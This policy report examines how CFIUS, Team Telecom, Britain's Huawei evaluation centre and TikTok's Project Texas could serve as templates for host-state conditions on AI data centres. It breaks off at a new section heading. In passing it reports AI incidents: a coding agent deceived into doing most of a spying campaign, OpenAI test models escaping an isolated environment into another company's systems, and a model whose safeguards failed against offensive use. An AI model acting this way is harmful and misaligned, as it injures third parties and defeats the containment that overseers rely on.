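# National security mitigation agreements and vendor inspection regimes as templates for conditions on AI compute

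## The four regimes and the question they raise for AI data centres

In a mitigation agreement, a company accepts binding duties so that a government will permit an investment, licence or sale it considers risky. The company may have to, for example, keep customer records inside the country, let outside engineers read its source code, or clear new hires with the authorities. The government gets the investment or equipment and hopes the duties will control the risk.

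The United States has used agreements of this kind for decades, and Britain ran its own variant for equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. AI now gives other countries a reason to study them. The most capable AI models run in very large data centres, many of which American companies own, including some abroad. The country where a data centre is located, the host state, has the building and its power lines on its territory but doesn't automatically have any say over what goes on inside. Could it ask an American AI company for the kind of arrangement that the US government wanted from TikTok and the British government got from Huawei?

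### The four regimes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), established in 1975, is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. According to its annual report to Congress for 2025, companies mostly submit their deals voluntarily, but the committee can also call in a deal that nobody reported. It has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk that other laws don't address, it can agree mitigation measures with the companies or impose them. The formal version is a national security agreement. If mitigation isn't enough, the case can go to the President, who may block the deal or force a sale. The committee is still operating in 2026, though gaps in government funding paused the deadlines on open cases for more than 120 days in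 2025.

Team Telecom is the nickname of a second group of departments (Justice, Defense and Homeland Security), which vets foreign involvement in American telecoms. The telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), issues the licences. The law firm Pillsbury's *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020) traces the practice to the 1990s. The group stayed informal until April 2020, when a White House order made it a standing committee under the Attorney General. The committee can advise the FCC to grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and Reed Smith, another law firm, describes the letter of agreement as one way of setting those conditions. The letters are binding, and in January 2026 the FCC settled what Pillsbury calls a first-of-its-kind enforcement action against the satellite company Marlink,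 which had broken its promise to restrict foreign employees' access to American customers' information.

Britain took a more hands-on approach. Engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examine Huawei products for security flaws. The centre opened in November 2010 under arrangements between Huawei and the government. Huawei owns it, but the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the British signals intelligence agency, chooses which products it examines and sponsors the staff's security clearances. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). In 2022, however, the government directed 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The telecoms minister told a Commons committee that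 this work was on track, according to Hansard's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025). By June 2024 the government had also ended the work of the committee that oversaw Huawei's risks, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

Project Texas was the agreement TikTok tried to negotiate with CFIUS after President Trump ordered its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business in 2020. *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) describes the plan from notes the two took at a company briefing (Perault's university centre had received TikTok funding). A separate American subsidiary would hold the sensitive work, and the software company Oracle would host the app and check its code. Congress wasn't satisfied, and in 2024 it passed a law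 requiring a sale or a ban. A joint venture followed in January 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that it looks a lot like Project Texas with new owners. ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent and still owns the recommendation algorithm. Oracle owns 15 per cent and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), also audits whether the venture keeps to the national security terms it agreed to. The new ownership satisfied the White House, which lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices in August 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices*, 2026).

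CFIUS and Team Telecom are approval processes in which a company seeks permission for something and officials decide on what terms to grant it. HCSEC and Project Texas are arrangements for what happens after approval, each designed for a single company. A host state would need both, because a right to impose conditions is worth little without a workable idea of what they should be, and even a good inspection plan won't work if the company can simply decline it.

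### What a host state is hosting

Compute means computing power, and hosted compute means AI chips and data centres that a foreign company owns, runs or rents in a host state. It helps to consider the building, the chips and the model separately, because different companies may control them.

The building is land, a grid connection, cooling and guards. The chips are specialised processors, racks of them, tied together by a fast internal network. Often a hyperscaler owns both: one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent computing power to everyone else. The model belongs to whoever trained it. A company that trains the most capable general-purpose models is a frontier AI developer; OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. (Google is a hyperscaler and a frontier developer at once, so the roles can also sit in one firm.)

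The developer guards the model weights most closely. These are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Moving the chips would take a fleet of lorries, but someone could copy the weights, the most valuable thing on the site, over a network cable overnight.

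A host also has to know which of two jobs the chips are doing. One is training, which produces a model. The developer runs a huge body of data through thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months, and each step adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve it. The software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. For the host, this is one long and fairly private event, with few outside users to protect yet. An inspector could ask how many chips the run uses, what data goes in, who can reach the checkpoints, and what dangerous abilities the partly trained model shows in tests. If the inspector finds something alarming, there is still time to act before the public gets the model.

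Inference is running a model to answer requests. The weights don't change, and the requests may come from millions of people. Here an inspector would care about where the company stores what people type, which requests it refuses, what it does when it spots a customer planning a crime, and whether the service will stay up if a hospital comes to depend on it. The model may well have been trained on another continent, in a run the host never had a chance to inspect. The developer can also run copies of the same weights in several countries, so shutting down one site moves the traffic to another.

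Training and inference are hard to separate in practice. In much of modern training, the model attempts enormous numbers of tasks and learns from the graded results, and producing those attempts is inference. A developer can also switch the same chips between training and inference within a day. A host that set conditions only for "training sites" would therefore invite disputes about what a site was being used for at a given time.

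### A 300-megawatt data centre

Suppose a data centre in a middle power draws 300 megawatts. A middle power here is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer of its own, such as Japan, Korea, Canada or the UK. An American hyperscaler owns the building and the chips and leases them to an American frontier developer, which trains models there and serves them to customers in the host state and beyond. If we assume a round two kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, the site holds about 150,000 chips.

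The lease divides knowledge of the site between the hyperscaler and the developer. The hyperscaler knows who enters, which racks are live and how much power they draw, but it may know little about what its tenant is computing. The developer knows what it is computing and controls the weights, but it doesn't control entry to the site or employ the technicians who replace broken machines. An inspector with access to only one company would see only part of what happens there. Britain could settle the arrangements for HCSEC with Huawei alone, but this host needs both companies to sign up to duties that fit together.

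Conditions on AI compute would almost certainly include inspection, which could mean anything from counting racks to testing a model before its release. An electrical engineer can check a power meter, but testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon takes specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire. HCSEC had a narrower field to cover, yet its Oversight Board still expected it to struggle with hiring in 2021 because demand for skilled security people exceeded supply.

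The host would also want to be told about incidents such as an intruder on the network, a theft of weights, or a model that helped a customer attack a power grid. Perault and Sacks reported that the Project Texas plan would have given Oracle one day to alert CFIUS to any sign of a critical security threat in TikTok's code. A deadline like that only works if both sides agree on what counts as an incident. This is fairly easy for a break-in but much harder for a model that starts behaving in ways its developer didn't intend, since the developer may spend weeks working out whether anything happened.

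The host government could also have a say in decisions such as who runs the site, whether the tenant may transfer its lease to another company, and whether it may train a much more capable model there than the one it described when it arrived. The mildest version is a duty to keep the host informed. A stronger one is prior non-objection, under which the company must give notice of a change and may proceed only if the government does not object. A board seat would be stronger still, but it's far from obvious which board, because the decisions that matter most to the host are probably made at the developer's headquarters in the United States.

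Last, the host might want to be able to stop operations. It can cut the electricity, which comes from its own grid, but that would stop the hospital's service along with the dangerous training run and would not affect copies of the weights elsewhere. To be useful, the host's power to stop operations would have to apply to a single run or model, which requires the cooperation of the companies it targets. Dependence also makes stopping slow. Britain's 2022 direction to remove Huawei from its 5G networks gave operators until the end of 2027 to finish.

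### Borrowing from regimes built for other risks

Governments built these four regimes for other risks. CFIUS examines what a foreign owner might do with an American business, and Team Telecom examines who can get access to networks and customer records. HCSEC looks for flaws in telecoms equipment. Perault and Sacks list three official concerns about TikTok: Chinese access to Americans' data, Chinese influence over what Americans see, and software that nobody could trust. In each case the danger came from a hostile outsider or from bad engineering that would let one in. Some of this also applies to the 300-megawatt site, where the model weights are worth stealing. But a host may also fear that a model will do serious harm even if its developer is honest and its security works, and none of the four regimes was designed for that risk.

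The timing also differs, because CFIUS mostly rules once. When it closes a case, the deal gets what the committee calls a safe harbour, and officials can reopen it only in special circumstances, such as a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement. That is sensible when someone is buying a factory, but a data centre might hold a new model every few months, and the model that ends up worrying the host could be one that nobody had planned when the parties signed.

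So a host has to test each part of a regime before borrowing it, because a part that worked well in its original setting may not work for AI data centres. HCSEC could examine source code because engineers wrote it and other engineers can read it. A file of model weights contains a trillion numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them what the model will do.

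## What security conditions and safety conditions are each meant to prevent

A security condition is a duty meant to stop a hostile actor from spying, stealing, sabotaging or cutting off supply, while a safety condition is meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm even when its developer is honest. For security, the host of the 300-megawatt data centre might ask the American developer to promise that only vetted staff will be able to copy the model weights. For safety, it might also ask for a promise that no hospital will use a new model to check drug doses until tests show how often it gets them wrong.

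Ordinary English already makes roughly this distinction. As the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out, people talk about safety when a thing might be faulty in itself, like an aircraft or a reactor, and about security when they fear an attack. (Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.)

### Five questions to ask of any condition

| Question | Security condition | Safety condition |
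|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the host fear? | A hostile owner, government, thief or insider | Possibly nobody's: harm can happen while everyone acts in good faith |
| What counts as failure? | Somebody gets in, copies, tampers or cuts off supply | The system does more harm than the host has decided to tolerate |
| What evidence shows compliance? | Access logs, site inspections, attempted break-ins | Tests of the system in the setting where people will use it |
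| Does a new owner remove the risk? | Sometimes | No |
| Which law supports the duty? | Investment screening, trade-law security exceptions | Product and public safety law, general trade-law exceptions |

CFIUS regulations define a threat as "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to harm national security. CFIUS staff have also published a matrix of the eight most common kinds of risk, and all eight begin with a foreign person's intent and capability. The matrix describes one of them, product integrity, as the risk that a foreign owner will degrade something the government needs for national security missions. An honest owner's badly made product doesn't fit any of the eight, including product integrity.

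The matrix is only illustrative, so the statute matters more. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, published on GovInfo, lets the President block a deal only on credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". This wording doesn't mention intent, so a determined lawyer could argue that carelessly releasing a dangerous model is an "action". But CFIUS may mitigate only risks that arise from the transaction, and the sale didn't create the risk if the model was just as dangerous beforehand.

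Other countries may find the same gap in their own laws. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that British ministers must weigh the target, the triggering event and the acquirer when deciding whether to examine an investment, and matches these factors to the three parts of the CFIUS test.

It's also much easier to tell when a security condition has failed, because somebody has either copied the weights or not. A safety condition needs a threshold, because every useful system does some harm and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers now grade safety functions similarly, and the top grade allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the function is needed. AI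 models have no agreed equivalent. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to set one, and technologists only to measure the risk. If a host copied a developer's own safety policy into the agreement, the developer would be choosing the threshold.

Security and safety conditions also call for different evidence. CFIUS may accept only mitigation terms that allow for verifiable compliance, and many of its usual terms are easy to verify. For example, an inspector can check whether two networks are separate or whether an unauthorised employee can open a server room. For safety, Khlaaf and Myers West favour the traditional safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They compare it to aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design and would never certify "vehicles"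 in general. On this view, a safety condition should be specific, like the dosing test, because "the model must be safe" is too general to work as a condition.

They are less persuasive when they dismiss tests of what a model could do in the wrong hands as largely speculative. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites this result alongside a real AI-run spying campaign. A host can hardly omit such tests, although passing them wouldn't show that a model is safe for a hospital.

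### What a forced sale can and can't fix

A forced sale of the business is the most drastic remedy a security regime has. Two filings in the 2025 CFIUS caseload ended with a presidential order to divest an American business, and Congress chose the same remedy for TikTok.

Imagine that the host does the same and makes the American developer sell its local operation to a domestic telecoms company. If the new owner really controls the systems, headquarters in the United States can no longer order local staff to hand over customer records or switch off the service. That is a real gain. (It shrinks if the local company still depends on the American developer for a new model every few months, much as the TikTok venture still depends on an algorithm that ByteDance owns.)

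The change of owner, however, does not change the model. If it got one dose in 500 wrong under its American owner, it will still get one in 500 wrong under the telecoms company, which may have fewer people able to notice. HCSEC's engineers found a similar problem in Huawei's products, where the defects came from poor engineering rather than state interference and would have remained under a British owner.

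### Three cases that blur the line

An honest but careless company can fail to prevent the theft of its model weights, so the problem is not purely one of security, even though the remedies are locks, background checks and restricted networks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, sketches a regime in which the US government would inspect the developers of high-risk models and try to break into their systems. Even the CFIUS matrix allows for carelessness, since its category for technology transfer is meant to prevent leaks "whether intentional or unintentional".

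How strong security needs to be depends on what a thief could do with the model, and finding that out takes a safety test. Mitch and colleagues mention that Google tightened its security after judging that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. A host that wants proportionate security conditions therefore needs some safety testing as well.

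A customer who uses a model to attack others is harder to classify. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group persuaded the model it was doing defensive testing, and that the model then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Both definitions apply, because spies ran the operation and an honest developer's product did most of the spying. A model that was harder to trick or faster detection of suspicious accounts might have helped, but vetting Anthropic's shareholders would not have. An inspector would have to check both safeguards mostly by testing how the system behaves.

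The model's developer may not be present in the host state. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), and found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive operations. If a customer runs a model like that on rented chips in the host state, the hyperscaler is the only company in a position to watch for misuse.

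Some harm is unintended. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of a supposedly isolated environment and into another company's systems, which Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to poor containment rather than malice. A company can meet a duty to keep intruders out without containing its own models. Network isolation can serve both purposes, but an inspector who tests it only from the outside won't learn whether a model can get out. Conditions that start when a company releases a model to the public would also miss anything that goes wrong during testing.

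### Presenting safety duties as security duties

Governments have more freedom when they act on security grounds. American courts can't review the President's findings under section 721, and anyone challenging other decisions under that section must go to a single appeals court in Washington. A host whose law gives it similar freedom might be tempted to call the dosing test a security measure to avoid years of litigation.

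In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. But in a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. So the security label covers at least some of the risks that safety conditions are meant to prevent.

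Calling a condition a national security measure also has political appeal. The Center for AI Policy observes that governments increasingly see technology as a form of national power, while some people now associate "AI safety" with partisan arguments about emotional harm. The label is accurate for some duties, such as testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon.

### How far the trade-law exception reaches

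Trade law provides another argument for the security label. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, limits what governments can do to foreign service companies in sectors they have agreed to open. Its Article XIV bis lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which seems to permit almost anything.

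The rest of the sentence in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* narrows the exception to actions that relate to services supplying a military establishment, relate to nuclear materials, or are taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the United Nations Charter. If a data centre serves hospitals and office workers, a worry about drug doses would not meet the military or emergency condition.

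WTO panels have taken these limits seriously when interpreting the matching exception for trade in goods. In 2019, a panel ruled that governments can generally define their own security interests but that the WTO may check whether they invoke them in good faith (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Russia won that case because its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency. The United States lost in 2022, when it tried to justify requiring a "China" label on goods from Hong Kong. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement, WT/DS597/R* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) concludes that the panel set a high threshold, since it found no emergency where relations had not completely broken down. A host would struggle to show anything like that breakdown in its relations with an American ally.

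The United States rejects this sort of review. It appealed the 2022 ruling to a WTO appeals body that it had paralysed by blocking new appointments. In March 2026 it proposed that each government should decide for itself both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed situations exists. According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would then only note that a government had invoked the exception. If members adopted this, Washington would have little legal ground to object when a host used the exception against an American developer, though it could still have other ways to respond. The Biden administration's 2024 version would have let a country hurt by a security measure seek a rebalancing of trade benefits without challenging the measure itself. According to IELP Blog, it was unclear whether the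 Trump administration still agreed with that approach.

Safety duties have their own exception in GATS Article XIV, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures to enforce safety laws. Unlike the security exception, it omits the words "which it considers", so the host would have to defend the necessity of its test before a panel. The host also couldn't apply the test as arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. That burden seems reasonable for a well-designed dosing test.

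Some safety duties may not need an exception under GATS. In sectors a country has fully opened, GATS prohibits compulsory joint ventures and caps on foreign shareholding, which governments tend to impose when they fear foreign owners. A testing rule that applies equally to every company is much less likely to break a commitment, provided it doesn't give local firms a competitive advantage.

### The case against the security label

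Secrecy is a serious drawback of handling safety tests as security files. Section 721 forbids publishing what companies file, with exceptions that include Congress and, for national security purposes, allied governments. That rule suits a server room's floor plan, but a hospital needs to know how often a model gets doses wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that corporate secrecy and military classification together keep AI systems from independent scrutiny. They are writing about American defence, where the problem is presumably worst, but a host that treated safety tests this way would extend some of it to civilian systems.

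Wide discretion also makes it easy to overreach, as with the US directive of June 2026 that restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and led to their withdrawal worldwide. Another danger is that a company's home government may retaliate when the company is accused of being a security threat. A safety rule that applies to every developer involves no accusation against a particular company.

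The national security label can even help companies resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes the case against meaningful rules nearly irresistible, and it quotes OpenAI, Google and Amazon citing national security in their advice to the US government. If a host justifies its safety tests on security grounds, a developer can reply that delay is the greater security risk.

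In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts critical of the British renaming worried that a narrow definition of security might leave out problems such as biased decisions. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, responded that the cyber vulnerabilities in frontier models themselves threaten national security.

The biggest problem is that security officials tend to write security duties. The measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 included separate networks, limits on facility access, approved directors and restrictions on equipment location. A company could comply with all of them and still serve a model that gets the doses wrong. The host of the 300-megawatt site would do better to give its two promises, staff vetting and the dosing test, separate legal bases. The vetting can rest on security powers and stay confidential, while the dosing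 test should have a published threshold and bind whoever owns the model.

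## How governments get companies to accept conditions

Staff vetting and a dosing test both cost a company money and reduce its control, so the host of the 300-megawatt site needs a way to make the hyperscaler and the developer accept them. A government can usually do this because the company needs a permission it can't get any other way. Governments differ in what they can withhold and for how long.

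### A CFIUS case from filing to decision

Suppose a foreign company agrees to buy an American maker of network software. The law requires a filing for some deals, particularly those involving critical technologies, but often the buyer can choose whether to file. It can send CFIUS a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a 45-day review.

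A buyer that can choose whether to file has a good reason to do so, because only a filing can bring the safe harbour. Without it, the buyer risks being forced to sell the business years later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, an American business it had bought in 2020. Suirui didn't comply, so the Justice Department sued. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a federal court has since rejected the due process arguments of Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction. Such cases are rare. In 2025 the committee considered "thousands" of unfiled deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

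If the review doesn't settle the matter, CFIUS opens an investigation, as it did for 114 of the 207 notices in 2025. Officials must base any measures on a risk analysis. If they find a risk, they might propose that the software company keep its customer records in the United States and let only approved staff see them.

The buyer can accept the conditions, abandon the purchase, or ask permission to withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the review and gives both sides more time to negotiate. If it does none of these, CFIUS can impose terms or refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

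Refusing conditions is risky because courts can't review the President's findings. Confidentiality rules also let a company withdraw fairly quietly, while a ban is public. Even a ban may not be final. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but after the change of president, CFIUS reviewed the deal again and adopted a mitigation agreement. Kirkland & Ellis caution against treating that case as a model because it involved an unusually public fight, a lawsuit and a new administration.

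### What happened to the 2025 cases

CFIUS adopted measures or conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12 per cent. It cleared 15 of these after entering into mitigation agreements. In seven more, the buyer was giving up the deal and the measures dealt with the remaining risks. In the other three, the committee adopted interim measures while it was still considering the case.

Companies withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. In most cases, CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider its terms. They refiled 51. They abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no terms that would resolve the risk or because they didn't accept the terms it proposed, and three more for commercial reasons.

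The published figures don't separate deals that no terms could fix from those where the company refused the terms, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. Still, the 51 refilings suggest that most companies keep negotiating after bad news.

Most buyers never face this choice, since almost nine in ten notices led to no measures. Companies probably file voluntarily in part because the most likely consequence is a delay. A host government that planned to attach conditions to every large AI data centre couldn't count on companies to do so willingly, so it would need to tie those conditions to a permission that they can't do without.

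### Telecoms licences

A company that wants to carry calls or data between the United States and a foreign country needs a licence from the FCC under section 214 of the Communications Act. The FCC refers applicants with foreign ownership of 10 per cent or more to Team Telecom, a group of security departments. If the departments think they can manage the risk, they negotiate an agreement with the applicant and ask the FCC to make compliance a condition of the licence. Executive Order 13913, which formalised the group in 2020, allows 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a second assessment.

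Before that order, the government lost most of its bargaining power once the FCC had issued a licence. *What Does Formalizing Team Telecom Mean for Telecommunications Licensees in the U.S.?* (Oriishi) examined more than 4,000 applications from January 2001 to April 2022. China Telecom received licences in 2001 and 2002 without any agreement, and officials couldn't demand one afterwards. They had to wait until the company filed another application in 2007, which they used to negotiate an agreement that also covered the old licences. Two licences that China Unicom received in 2002 had no such conditions for almost twenty years.

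Agreements became more common as officials grew warier of China. Oriishi counted 34 among the 3,237 applications that the FCC granted from 2001 to 2010, and 80 among the 978 it granted from 2011 to April 2020. The 2020 order was a bigger change because it let the committee re-examine existing licences without waiting for a new application. Between October 2021 and March 2022 the FCC revoked the licences of four Chinese companies, including China Telecom and China Unicom. Oriishi concludes that licence holders from other countries now run a greater risk of losing their licences too.

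### Market access without a statute

Britain got Huawei to accept the evaluation centre in 2010 without passing a law to require it. Huawei wanted to sell equipment to British telecoms operators, and the government could have made those sales much harder by openly doubting the equipment's security.

Officials can set up an arrangement like this quickly and adjust it without going to Parliament. But it lasts only while the company thinks the market is worth the trouble. Without a statute, officials would also have had little to enforce in court. Parliament did not give ministers the power to order a named supplier's equipment removed from British networks until 2021, and they used it against Huawei the next year.

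### British investment orders

Britain has had a general statute covering purchases of companies, the National Security and Investment Act, since January 2022. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors must get approval before they complete a deal, and ministers can call in other deals for assessment. After the assessment, ministers can issue a binding final order that sets conditions, blocks the deal or unwinds it. Unlike a CFIUS agreement, the order doesn't need the company's signature.

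British ministers rarely block a deal or impose conditions on it under the National Security and Investment Act. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures, reports that in the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders. Eight of the nine let the deal proceed on conditions, and three concerned data infrastructure. Buyers with British links received five of the orders and buyers with American links two, so a government can evidently use this power without treating the buyer's country as an enemy.

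One of the American buyers was IonQ, a quantum computing company acquiring a British rival. Under the UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025), it must keep "current and future generations" of the British company's quantum hardware in the UK, where the government can have it independently assessed. It must also keep the scientific and engineering work there. These conditions are close to what a host might want from an AI developer, and the hardware condition covers machines not yet designed. Ministers could ask for them because IonQ needed their approval for the purchase.

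Ministers can also act after a purchase, but it's slower. In May 2023 officials learned that a Chinese-backed buyer had already taken control of the chip designer FTDI. They called in the deal for review six months later and ordered a sale in November 2024, as Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025) recounts. The buyer challenged the order in court and lost. The government must call in an unnotified deal within six months of learning about it, according to Reed Smith's *National Security Investment Act 2021 impact on data center transactions*, and within five years of the deal overall.

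Conditions imposed years after a deal can be mild. The UK Government's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025) records that in July 2025 ministers approved two April 2022 investments in the telecoms company RETN on condition that it tell them about possible contracts with public authorities.

### Canada's attempt to close TikTok's offices

In November 2024, after a national security review, the Government of Canada (2024) ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian business but didn't block the app. TikTok therefore stood to lose its Canadian offices but keep its users there, which made the order a weak threat and a rather odd remedy. Geist (2026) argues in *Canadian TikTok Ban Called Off* that the order weakened privacy enforcement and cost Canadian culture millions in lost support.

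TikTok challenged the order, and in January 2026 the Federal Court set it aside. The government and TikTok had settled and jointly asked for the ruling, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order* (2026), so TikTok didn't win on the merits. The judge sent the case back to the industry minister for a new review.

That review ended on 9 March 2026, and TikTok was able to stay in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026) describes legally binding undertakings under which TikTok will install new controls on access to Canadians' data. An independent third-party monitor will audit those controls and keep verifying them. TikTok also promised stronger protections for children, a continued physical presence in Canada and investment in the cultural sector.

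On paper, Canada got far more by letting TikTok stay than it would have got by closing the offices. To end the national security case, TikTok also accepted a duty to protect children, which is mostly a safety matter and which security law alone might not have supported. A host could try to secure the dosing test the same way, although a duty accepted in a settlement binds only the company that accepts it.

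### Why some bargaining power lasts

Governments got the best terms when companies needed their approval before going ahead. IonQ accepted a duty covering future machines before it owned the company it was buying, while American officials waited five years for a second chance with China Telecom. Intervening late can work, but the Jupiter Systems and FTDI orders both led to court cases.

A government that can't withdraw an approval loses its leverage once the company has it. The 2020 order fixed this for telecoms licences. CFIUS has a narrower power to reopen a case if a company materially breaches its mitigation agreement.

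The company also has to want to stay, and a middle power is in a weaker position here than the United States. If a buyer abandons a deal under CFIUS review, the United States loses one investment among hundreds, but a country that has spent two years trying to attract an AI data centre loses the project it was negotiating for. Such a country can credibly threaten to refuse the project only if it can do without the site or has another bidder.

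Australia has tried offering an advantage instead. In March 2026 its government published expectations for data centre developers on matters such as energy, water, jobs and the national interest. The expectations don't change the law but signal which proposals the government will prioritise (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating the data centre boom*). Anthropic signed the first memorandum of understanding under them on 1 April. This approach requires little of the host government, but a company that already has its approvals has less reason to keep meeting the expectations.

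### Before and after construction

Before building the 300-megawatt site, the hyperscaler needs land, planning permission and a grid connection. At that stage it has spent little and can still take the project to another country, so the host's bargaining power depends on how scarce those things are elsewhere. If other countries have long queues for grid connections, the hyperscaler has good reason to accept many conditions in exchange for a firm offer of 300 megawatts.

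British guidance on energy projects shows how a host could use that moment. According to the UK Government's *Applicability of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers may call in an unbuilt wind farm when its developer applies for an operating licence, or an unbuilt energy storage project when its developer applies for a network connection. The guidance covers gas and electricity assets, not data centres, but a host could write a similar rule for large electricity users.

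After construction, the hyperscaler has much more to lose. Assuming each of the site's 150,000 chips cost $30,000, the chips alone cost $4.5 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, every idle day wastes about $2.5 million. A host government that threatened to withhold the operating permit at this stage could extract almost any concession, but only once. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and companies that anticipate it will demand guarantees before they build or will go elsewhere.

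The threat would also fall partly on the wrong company. Although the hyperscaler can't move the building, the developer can take its weights to another country if it can find enough spare chips there. The host therefore needs the developer itself to sign before the lease begins, and a rule barring the hyperscaler from leasing chips to anyone who hasn't signed.

A host government that waits can also lose its legal powers. Once British ministers clear an acquisition, they can't investigate it again unless someone gave them false or misleading information. A hyperscaler therefore has reason to notify them early, when the site is still empty and there is no tenant or AI model to raise concerns.

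### A new tenant or a new model

Suppose that three years later a different developer takes over half the site, or the original one starts training a far more capable model. If the site were in Britain, the investment act would give ministers an uneven set of powers:

| Event | Can ministers intervene under the act? |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler buys a British data centre company | Yes, and planned rules would make notification compulsory |
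| It buys land for a new site | Yes, if they suspect a security risk, but it needn't notify them |
| A new developer leases part of the site | Possibly, because a lease can give control over an asset |
| The existing tenant trains a much more capable model | Not on that ground, because nobody has acquired anything |

According to Reed Smith (2026), the government recently decided to add all data centres run by third parties to the sectors where buyers must notify it. Regulations are due later in 2026. The entry on leases is based on Clifford Chance's *Data centres and UK national security briefing* (2021), which warned that leasing even part of a data centre could fall under the act.

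A host can close most of these gaps by writing new approval points into the first agreement. Some measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 require a company to notify the government and wait for its non-objection before changing where it stores data. Moving data isn't an acquisition, so without such a term the government might never learn of the move.

An order can bind a company that nobody has chosen yet. In August 2024 British ministers made an order about a battery site at Immingham, triggered by an electricity generation licence. The UK Government's *Acquisition of control over an 80 megawatt battery energy storage system* (2024) lists among the parties "any Power Offtaker appointed" for the site, meaning whichever company contracts to take its power. The host could similarly bind "any tenant" of its data centre.

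Ordinary regulation does not need a trigger. The UK Government has set out a framework under which data centres of one megawatt or more would have to report significant incidents. The threshold is ten megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's IT needs. The 300-megawatt site would be well above both thresholds. But a duty to report incidents at a data centre would not give the government a say over the model that a tenant trains there.

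The agreement would have to define which new models need the host's non-objection, perhaps by training compute or by results on dangerous-capability tests, and set a deadline for the host's decision. Clifford Chance puts the median time from notification to final order in Britain at 122 working days, nearly six months. A developer that releases a model every few months would not accept that wait, since the model might already have a successor by the time the host decided.

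## Government-approved directors, security officers and vetoes over company decisions

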